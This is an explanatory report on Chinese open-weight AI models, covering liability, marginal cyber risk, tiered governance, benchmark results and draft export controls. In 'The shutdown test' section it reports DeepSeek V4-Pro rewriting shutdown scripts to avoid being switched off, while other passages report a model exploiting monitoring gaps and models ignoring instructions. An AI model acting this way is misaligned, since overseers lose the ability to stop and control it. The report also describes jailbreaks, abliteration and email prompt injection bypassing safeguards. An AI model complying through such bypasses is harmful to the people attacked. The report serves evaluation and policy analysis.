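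Feng Wen, MiniMax's chief architect, saw some advantage in having many participants. When a company adapts an open model to its own industry, she said, its staff and partners also work out how to use it safely. They may well understand the dangers in that industry better than the lab does. But this doesn't settle who should compensate a patient harmed by an adapted model.

Chinese legal scholars have mostly argued that people who give software away should carry less liability. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted the best-known proposal, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. Under the 2024 version, people who publish free code modules for building AI would not be liable for them if they clearly explained what the modules do and what risks they carry. People who give away a complete open-source AI system could have their liability reduced or removed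 if they showed that they had a compliance system that met national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

The Model Law is an academic draft. Cheung and Wang note that neither the legislature's standing committee nor the State Council asked for it, and that its full title has always called it an expert proposal. It could still influence a later law, since China intends to speed up its AI legislation, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026).

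One of its ideas now has official support. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 opinions on how judges should handle AI disputes. In Caixin's *AI治理：最高法院裁判规则先行* (2026), Li Jingbing calls them the first set of rules on AI cases from any country's highest court. If someone uses free AI code modules to infringe another person's rights, a court may excuse the developer who provided them, as long as the developer publicly explained their functions and safety risks, according to An (2026) in Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. In other open-source cases, judges should consider the licence, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed.

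Court officials explained that developers who give software away should have a lighter duty of care because they don't profit from licensing it and usually can't control what others do with it. An obvious objection is that the lab chose to give up that control. The disclosure condition partly answers this by giving labs that want protection a reason to look for dangers and tell users about them.

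It is unclear how much the rule would protect a lab like Moonshot. It covers "code modules" and does not expressly mention weights. An describes it as part of the court's guidance on intellectual property, so it may not help a developer if someone uses its model in a cyberattack. Moonshot also charges large hosts for the right to sell K3, and a judge might decide this makes the release commercial.

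### Marginal risk: a worked example

In *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* (2026), Fu Hongyu, Jia Kai and Peng Jingzhi argue that open-source AI has not produced any "incremental risk", the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do. English-speaking researchers usually call this marginal risk. If a criminal can write the same malware with an older model, publishing a new one doesn't make that criminal more dangerous. Fu and colleagues want regulators to base their rules on this added risk and to stop treating open-source AI as a separate, unchanging category.

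Suppose 1,000 people try a certain kind of cyberattack each year, and each uses the best tool available. If 4% succeed with the strongest model they can download today, there are 40 successful attacks a year.

| What a lab publishes | Chance of success with the best tool | Successful attacks a year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 40 | 0 |
| A model that would give attackers a 3% chance | 4% | 40 | 0 |
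| A model that would give attackers a 10% chance | 10% | 100 | 60 |

The second row favours release because any criminals who use the new model could have done at least as well without it. Newspapers may still blame the model for their attacks, but a regulator who counted every attack involving it would greatly overstate the harm from publishing it.

The third row is different because the new model is the strongest one available to download. Attackers have no equally good substitute, so the release adds 60 attacks a year. It might add more, since an easier method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

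Better closed models somewhat reduce the number of successful attacks that an open release adds. Suppose a closed American model would give attackers a 12% chance of success if they could use it freely, but its filters and account checks cut that to 5%. There would then be 50 successful attacks without the open release, and the release would add another 50. So it isn't enough for a Chinese lab to point out that American companies have stronger models, because an attacker who can't get past a closed model's guardrails gains little from its extra ability.

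Defenders can reduce the harm too. If the new model helps them stop half of the 100 attacks, the total returns to 50 and the release adds no successful attacks. If they stop only a quarter, 75 attacks succeed and the release still adds 25. The argument that open models help defenders therefore depends on how quickly organisations with weak security use them.

The added risk may also be temporary. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly three months ahead of the best American open model. If another company would have published an equally strong model three months later, the first release adds three months of extra attacks, or 12 or 13 attacks at a rate of 50 a year. But if the Chinese release prompted its American rival to publish sooner, this calculation understates the release's effect.

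Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. If 40 attacks succeed at first, and five labs in turn each publish a model that raises attackers' chance of success by a quarter, the number of successful attacks rises to 50 after the first release and to about 122 after the fifth. The total triples, even though each lab can correctly say that its model was only a little more dangerous than the last one.

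### When the strongest open model is Chinese

Fu and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos and more than five months before Moonshot released K3's weights. Their argument fits a lab that is catching up with other open models. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of every other open model, so Moonshot could no longer point to an equally capable one already available to download. It could still argue that K3.1 Pro added little in a particular area, such as biology, but it would need tests to show this.

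Some experts expect the Chinese government to change its view as the models improve. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might decide models with Mythos-like abilities were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

Webster is less sure that a stronger model would be enough to change officials' minds. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos also required skilled security experts and a lot of computing power. To gain much from a Chinese release, an attacker would need the expertise to use it, the hardware to run it and a reason to attack. China was already vulnerable to foreign governments, so its officials may not think that one more tool makes much difference. These points are a good reason not to judge a model's danger from a benchmark alone. But the more work a model can do by itself, the less skill its user needs, so the protection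 Webster describes will probably weaken.

Chinese experts have also told Webster that American labs would probably encounter any new danger first because their models are ahead, so Chinese officials could watch what happened and stop a dangerous release in time. That was more reassuring when the gap was about six months. K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind when its weights came out. Within those two months, officials would have to notice the problem in American models, work out whether Chinese models shared it, and decide what to do.

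The warning might not come at all, because Anthropic can restrict a hosted model before it causes a serious accident, which would leave Chinese officials with little to learn from. Some dangers are also more likely to appear first in open models, because users can remove their safeguards.

### Two voluntary frameworks

Chinese institutions have tried to turn these arguments into ways of measuring risk. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the CAC. The framework is technical guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow. It lists, among other risks, that a flaw in a base model can spread to products built on it. This matters particularly for a family like Qwen, which has very many derivatives.

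The committee proposed grading AI risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. The provider of a hosted model can find out all three. A lab about to publish weights can test the model's capability, but it can only guess who will use the model and for what. Someone might use the same model to summarise complaints for a hotel or to plan attacks on a power company.

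The other framework deals specifically with the most capable models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and revised it in 2026. It sets "red lines" for dangers that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. A developer can release a model below the yellow lines with ordinary precautions. Between the two sets of lines, it should add stronger safeguards and control who can use the model, and above a red line it should stop.

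The middle category is the hardest for an open-weight lab to apply, because the lab cannot control who uses a model once anyone can download it. If its model crosses a yellow line, the lab may therefore have to either host the model instead of releasing the weights, or weaken it before release.

The two organisations consider a model's abilities, the setting in which it runs and who might misuse it. Webster similarly argues that danger depends partly on the user. A lab that publishes weights can no longer influence where the model runs or who uses it, so it has a stronger reason to be careful about the abilities it releases.

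### The May 2026 roundtable

In May 2026 the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held a roundtable on open source. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file information about it with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would come under export controls.
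- Developers would in principle not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only in a limited way within a strictly controlled group.

Under this scheme, a small model for summarising documents would presumably belong in the first tier, and Kimi K3 in the second. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon would be a clear candidate for the third. Models are harder to place when their most useful abilities are also their most dangerous, such as finding faults in software.

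Export controls usually apply when a company sends a product to a particular foreign buyer. But putting weights on Hugging Face makes them available in almost every country at once, so under the middle tier, an export licence for an open model would in effect be permission to publish it.

Cheung and Wang summarise the top tier as confining the most sensitive models to domestic use. That is a reasonable interpretation of a strictly controlled group, but the restriction would be hard to enforce. If 100 Chinese companies each received the weights, a single leak could put the model on the internet permanently. The government could reduce this danger by letting companies use the model on secure servers without giving them the weights, but the model would then hardly be open.

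Gu Lingyun, who warned at the same meeting that nobody can recall published weights, also gave a reason to keep releasing them. Gu called open weights in China "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. Zhang and Xu argue similarly that users who run a model themselves gain control over data and access. For these scholars, releasing a model can create one security risk while reducing another. It helps that the Chinese word *anquan* generally means both safety and security.

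Chen's proposal has no legal force. It came from one speaker at an event that the court organised, and a court that hears intellectual property cases does not decide which models a company may release. In their opening summary, Cheung and Wang write that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance, but they later describe the idea as a discussion among legal scholars and in party media, which fits their evidence better.

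The general idea has wider support. Zhou Hui, Zhang Huibin and Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law in Beijing, have argued for rules that vary with a system's type and risk. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the tiers to the public. The chair's statement from that month's Shanghai conference also supported exploring "classified and tiered management", according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). That passage is about AI in general, so it doesn't show that the government had accepted Chen's rules for open models.

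### Can anyone grade a model reliably?

At Wuzhen, Liu rejected the idea of grading models by capability, which would restrict access to strong models, leave weak ones unrestricted and put conditions on those in between. He objected that people may underestimate what a model can do. Years later, better post-training could bring out abilities in an open model that nobody noticed at release.

Moonshot's own results support him. More post-training turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, which about three months later solved more than twice as many tasks on the company's exploit test. Most outsiders lack the resources Moonshot used for that training, but K3's weights were public, so other well-equipped teams could have tried something similar. A regulator who had graded K3 on its July score would have badly underestimated how capable it could become with more training.

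CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from a Washington research institute, describes the same problem for officials who control releases. It argues that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, they will sometimes misjudge which models are safe to release, and an open model they wrongly approve will spread around the world.

Liu concluded that grading cannot solve the underlying problem and that society needs protection outside the model. He suggested better laws, industry standards and more safety infrastructure, according to Economic Information Daily's *乌镇峰会话“开源” 传递哪些声音* (2026). For example, banks can fix flaws in their software, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. These precautions work against new Chinese models and also against American and older models, which Chinese release rules cannot cover. But putting them in place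 takes longer than publishing a model.

His objection to grading is also a reason to be more careful with releases. If testers tend to underestimate a model and nobody can recall it once it is released, officials should set the threshold lower than they would for a hosted service. They could also have experts fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks before release and grade it on the result. This wouldn't reveal everything that better methods might later bring out, but it would be more realistic than testing only the version the lab plans to publish.

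## What do tests show about the dangers of Chinese open-weight models?

By autumn 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models could build working attacks on widely used software, and they rarely refused if the request looked like ordinary security work. They still trailed the best closed models at hacking by roughly half a year. British officials had reported a rise in attacks by people using cheap open models, but said the attackers relied on familiar methods. The evidence on biological weapons is much more limited.

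### How well can the models hack?

A flaw in a program becomes dangerous once somebody writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well AI models write exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of possible steps it completes, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

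Most results in the table come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published in July. Kimi K3's score comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Z.ai itself supplied the GLM-5.3 figure, which ChinaTechNews reported in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

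| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |

Small differences don't mean much here, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint study. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

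The two governments also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone gave it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a much harder target.

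They published this on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. For the comparison, they switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Anyone who downloads K3 gets all of its capabilities, but an attacker who signs up for the ordinary American service gets less than the tests measured.

### How far behind are they?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before K3's weights came out, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The institute thinks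 it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its methods to get the most out of them.

In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, where Barry works, estimated in May that the general gap was four months. Chinese open models therefore seem to be further behind in hacking than in AI overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's estimate and may have shortened the gap.

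Defenders with early access to models like Mythos can make repairs during the gap, and how much they repair matters at least as much as how long the gap lasts.

### Did GLM-5.2 really match Mythos?

In the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 was claimed to nearly equal Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the debate over restricting Mythos was already moot by June because open models had caught up.

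CAISI's results don't support this. GLM-5.2 earned well under half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. It also solved 39.3% of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve hidden text, while Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. Neither test measures how well a model searches unfamiliar software for unknown flaws, so GLM-5.2 could be better at that. But it would be surprising if a model so far behind on the related skills had nearly caught up on this one.

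The claim fits GLM-5.3 much better. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company also tried the model on real software with universities and Chinese security firms, and together they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*. Z.ai benefits from impressive results, and skilled people took part in the search. Still, more than 1,000 of the flaws were of medium or high severity, so the model's ability probably extends beyond the benchmark.

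Outsiders broadly agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step up:

- Anthropic's researchers found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They add that CAISI had judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
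- The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous. Irregular and the Japanese institute don't compete with Z.ai, so their results are more credible, though no more reassuring about the danger.

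GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. If GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos, the gap would be shorter than Epoch's figure of six to seven months. It most likely came close on some tasks and remained behind on others. It completed only 3 of 13 long attacks at least once, which suggests that it was weaker at sustaining a long operation than at writing a single exploit.

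### A $1,000 attack on Firefox

Epoch AI provided the most concrete demonstration in October 2026. Mozilla develops the code for its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can see the repair to a security flaw before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the repair, work out what the flaw was and attack people who don't have the update yet. This used to take a lot of time and expertise.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. This worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

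After reading the repairs, the model still had to combine several attack stages to get past Firefox's other protections, which blocked access to the file. For the most recent versions, it also used a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

Although the price was low, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, much of it on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. A criminal would have to do some of the same preparation, though probably not all of it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000 on computing.

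The experiment makes Webster's point that Mythos needed skilled experts to find software flaws less reassuring. Ament and colleagues designed it to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and the model diagnosed its own crashes and dropped approaches that weren't working. But they make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster.

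### Do the models refuse?

A model that can write an exploit may still refuse when asked. Testers check for refusals by asking directly and by trying jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a story.

Early safety results for DeepSeek's models were poor or missing. In its paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025, the company rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and said that its external risk controls made the service considerably safer. Later that month, NIST tested a newer version of R1 against more recent American models. With a common jailbreak, R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Both findings can be true, because a model can be about as safe as an older rival in ordinary use and still readily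 comply with harmful requests when jailbroken. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, it reported no safety tests, which Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized.

By mid-2026 refusals had improved in some situations but were still almost absent in others. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI gave it, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks, it never refused during up to 300 rounds of work. The safety non-profit SaferAI likewise found that it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

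The framing probably explains most of the difference. Companies pay people to build exploits to test their own defences, and the steps are the same as for a criminal attack. Training a model to recognise bad intentions doesn't help if the user doesn't reveal them. K3 didn't refuse this kind of work either. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally did, but the British testers got past the refusals by asking again.

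Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was a more serious case. It warned about the model's hacking ability at launch and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work doesn't seem to have achieved much. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison. But Ament and colleagues, who described their Firefox work as a security exercise, met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting the model.

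All these results are minimum estimates of the danger, because the testers used only prompts. CAISI notes that someone with the weights can also use abliteration, which finds and removes the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests.

Safeguards can also protect the user. An agent reading someone's email may find a message with hidden instructions to forward private files, and a badly trained agent may follow them. CAISI tried published attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model also resisted new attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. Users have no reason to remove this protection, so unlike refusals, it is likely to remain in place after the weights are released.

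### The shutdown test

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, is the broadest public evaluation of a Chinese open model so far. It covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It compares the August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro with its April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia designed the tests, interpreted the results, and agreed its fee before it knew the outcome. DeepSeek could not revise or veto anything. These are good terms for an independent evaluation, although an evaluator that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to be lenient. The report's most widely repeated finding is unflattering to DeepSeek, which makes the report more credible.

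That finding was about how often the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Press reports gave both figures correctly.

In a typical test of this kind, the model works through a series of computer tasks. Partway through, it learns that a script will soon switch it off, and it has permission to edit files, including that script. The testers count how often it disables the script. A high rate shows that the model can interfere with its own shutdown and sometimes does, but not that it wants to survive, because it may be treating the script as an obstacle to finishing its work. The rate can also change a lot with the wording of the instructions.

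Concordia found that the model frequently recognised the shutdown test as a test. The 40% figure is too low if the model behaved better because it suspected it was being watched, but may be too high if it treated the test as a puzzle. Either way, the result doesn't mean the model would do this in 40% of ordinary jobs.

The difference between the two rates is more informative, because downloading the weights doesn't include the guardrails. A hospital that downloads V4-Pro gets the model that produced the 40% figure unless it adds guardrails of its own. A simpler precaution, which it can also take, is to keep the model from accessing its shutdown controls.

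Other testers have seen similar behaviour. In October a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. For now, the models' limited abilities restrict the danger. Concordia judged that V4-Pro had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

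Concordia's results on deliberate attacks apply more directly to misuse. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to its answers. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, depending on the subject. Concordia reached the model through an API and didn't retrain it, so a determined user with the weights could probably do more damage.

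### Biological and chemical weapons

Concordia AI found that V4-Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests. It thought the model could make tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences easier for people with little training. This is everyday work for biologists, but it could also help someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. V4-Pro also had considerable knowledge of chemistry, though other models did better on hazardous compounds and advanced reasoning.

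Chinese open-weight models have weaker refusals than American models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore score as more dangerous than a short correct one, even though the wrong answer might set an attacker back by months.

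None of this shows how much a person could achieve with the model's help. To measure that, researchers would have to give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, ask both groups to do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, and compare the results. Neither Concordia nor CAISI tried this. Biological work also requires equipment, materials and practical skill, which a model can't supply, so a high score on written questions is weaker evidence of danger than a working exploit.

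A lag of a few months between open and closed models is not much comfort. Transformer noted in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models might soon help novices develop biological weapons. If they were right, open models a few months behind would have reached the same point during 2026, without the guardrails those companies relied on. The companies might have exaggerated their models' abilities to promote them, but they also had a reason not to, because such warnings invite regulation.

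### Has real harm followed?

The best official evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

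This is evidence that open models contribute to real attacks, but it doesn't show how much they add. Some attackers were using closed models through resold accounts, and others might have done the same if no good open model had existed. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but closed models were also improving during those months.

Open models may help attackers most by making attacks cheaper. According to UK AISI, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Claude. This matters a lot for the kind of attack UK AISI described, a simple one on a poorly protected target, where making many attempts is more useful than being clever.

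It also matches what security workers had been saying. In September, Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that attackers were clearly using AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of their operations. He had seen little sign that they were regularly using it to create zero-days, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Old, unrepaired flaws still worked well enough for them.

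In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered those risks after October brought so many disclosures of serious flaws that some people called it "Black October". Lambert has long supported open models, so his concern carries some weight. But a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, and he thought the surge partly reflected a large effort to repair the internet. He was also wary of reading too much into that month's theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because the industry has had large thefts for years.

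The harm will be hard to count more accurately because a person who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server leaves no record with Z.ai. Even if investigators recover the malicious code, they may have no way to tell whether a Chinese model, an American model, or a person wrote it.

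## How is the Chinese government changing the rules on release?

In 2026 the Chinese government began setting up a system to track and license AI technology leaving the country, but it did not stop open releases. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list and told exporters to start registering transfers that same day. Under the draft, a lab that publishes restricted technology would get its licence automatically, and models already public would be exempt. There was no sign of a final list by early December. The draft gives officials a record of releases and perhaps a way to stop them later, but it doesn't require labs to test their models for danger.

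### Mythos and the summer meetings

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities feared that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 sells security software to the government, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

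Restricting Chinese models would not reduce this fear, because the United States already has Mythos. But it could reduce a different danger, which Trivium China described in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). If a Chinese lab published an equally capable model, American attackers who couldn't get Mythos could use the Chinese one against China. They could also use it against other countries, which might blame Beijing for allowing the release.

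Washington had also shown how a government could control such a model by working with Anthropic to decide who could use it. Trivium thought Beijing wanted a similar power, and pointed out that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who could have it. China's content rules mostly apply once someone offers a chatbot to the public.

On 29 June Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that discussed AI safety. The meeting called for "holding the bottom line on AI safety", better systems for testing and certification, and a tiered approach, according to Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026). Trivium inferred that Beijing was preparing to control model releases, but the lines it quotes don't mention releases or open weights.

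Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to AI models. Its account of the talks relied entirely on unnamed sources. Three said the talks covered the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two said that MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, had discussed limits on both closed and open models, and two said that the scope was still undecided and might include only future models. Only one said that officials had discussed making theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. MOFCOM, the planning agency and the three companies did not respond to Reuters.

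Two weeks later the Financial Times reported a more specific proposal to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of China's best models while still letting them use the models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Officials were also asking companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. Some in the industry warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make Chinese models less competitive abroad.

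The Financial Times said the proposals might go into the next revision of the export catalogue. MOFCOM published a draft revision in October, which makes the reports of talks more credible but doesn't confirm every detail. The draft was much milder on downloads than the proposals.

### Xi asks for openness and control

Xi Jinping spoke at the Shanghai AI conference on 17 July, between the two reports. He said China must encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to keep releasing weights, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi included openness in the first of his four "views" on AI, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability".

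In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security, and security a precondition of development. The rules on generative AI likewise say the state must give both equal emphasis. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims for open models.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's forum that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She cautioned that when Chinese officials talk about control, they may also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She couldn't tell whether the reported export controls came from fear of dangerous AI or of valuable know-how leaking abroad.

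Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that safety used to come near the end of Chinese leaders' speeches, if at all. She linked its new prominence to the progress of Chinese models, which had made the dangers seem closer. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

MOFCOM later justified its October draft partly by citing AI's "inherent and secondary" risks, a phrase Xi had used in the speech. The officials who wrote the draft probably wanted to show that they were following his instructions, but they had started work on it before he spoke.

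### What the draft covers

MOFCOM and the science ministry want to revise the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited part, and exporters need a licence for anything in the restricted part, which is much longer. CSET describes the catalogue as one of the three main documents that list what China controls. The other two cover dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. They belong to a separate, parallel legal system, according to the law firm Han Kun's *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026).

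In Announcement No. 48, the two ministries propose to add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Across the three fields, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. In several cases the draft prohibits a more sensitive version of something it restricts:

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
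|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set level of performance |
| Hacking | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI that helps find software flaws |

Core data, the most protected category in Chinese data law, concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. Important data is the category below it. Model size makes no difference here, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation of the draft by Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account. These entries are more likely to affect a company that builds a model for a ministry or a power grid than a lab that trains on public web pages.

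The draft would also restrict some hardware technologies, including the design of AI chips with stacked components, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It covers the fast connections between the chips in a large cluster as well.

The thresholds for large models matter most to the open-weight labs. Yuyuan Tantian names three: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion weights, and ability among the world's top ten. It doesn't say whether a model has to meet one or all three. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models above 2 trillion weights would be restricted, which suggests that size alone is enough.

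The answer could determine whether the rules cover models like Kimi K3, because training a very large model may take less computing than its size suggests. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight for each token, so a model that used 2 trillion weights for every token would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But most of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model that used 50 billion would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about nine times what Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

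Size is also a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 are above the size threshold, but DeepSeek V4-Pro and the much smaller GLM-5.3 are below it. Yet GLM-5.3 was the open model whose hacking ability most alarmed testers in the autumn. The ability threshold or the entry on finding software flaws might still cover it.

Like Huang Li's proposed negative list, the entry on malicious code raises a difficulty, because a broad reading would cover China's best coding models. A narrow reading, limited to tools built for malicious code, fits better with MOFCOM's statement that most AI technology could still leave the country freely.

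### Registration and automatic licences

The ministries asked for comments on the list by 15 November, but exporters have had to register since 16 October. The announcement requires a company to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers transfers that had begun but were not yet complete.

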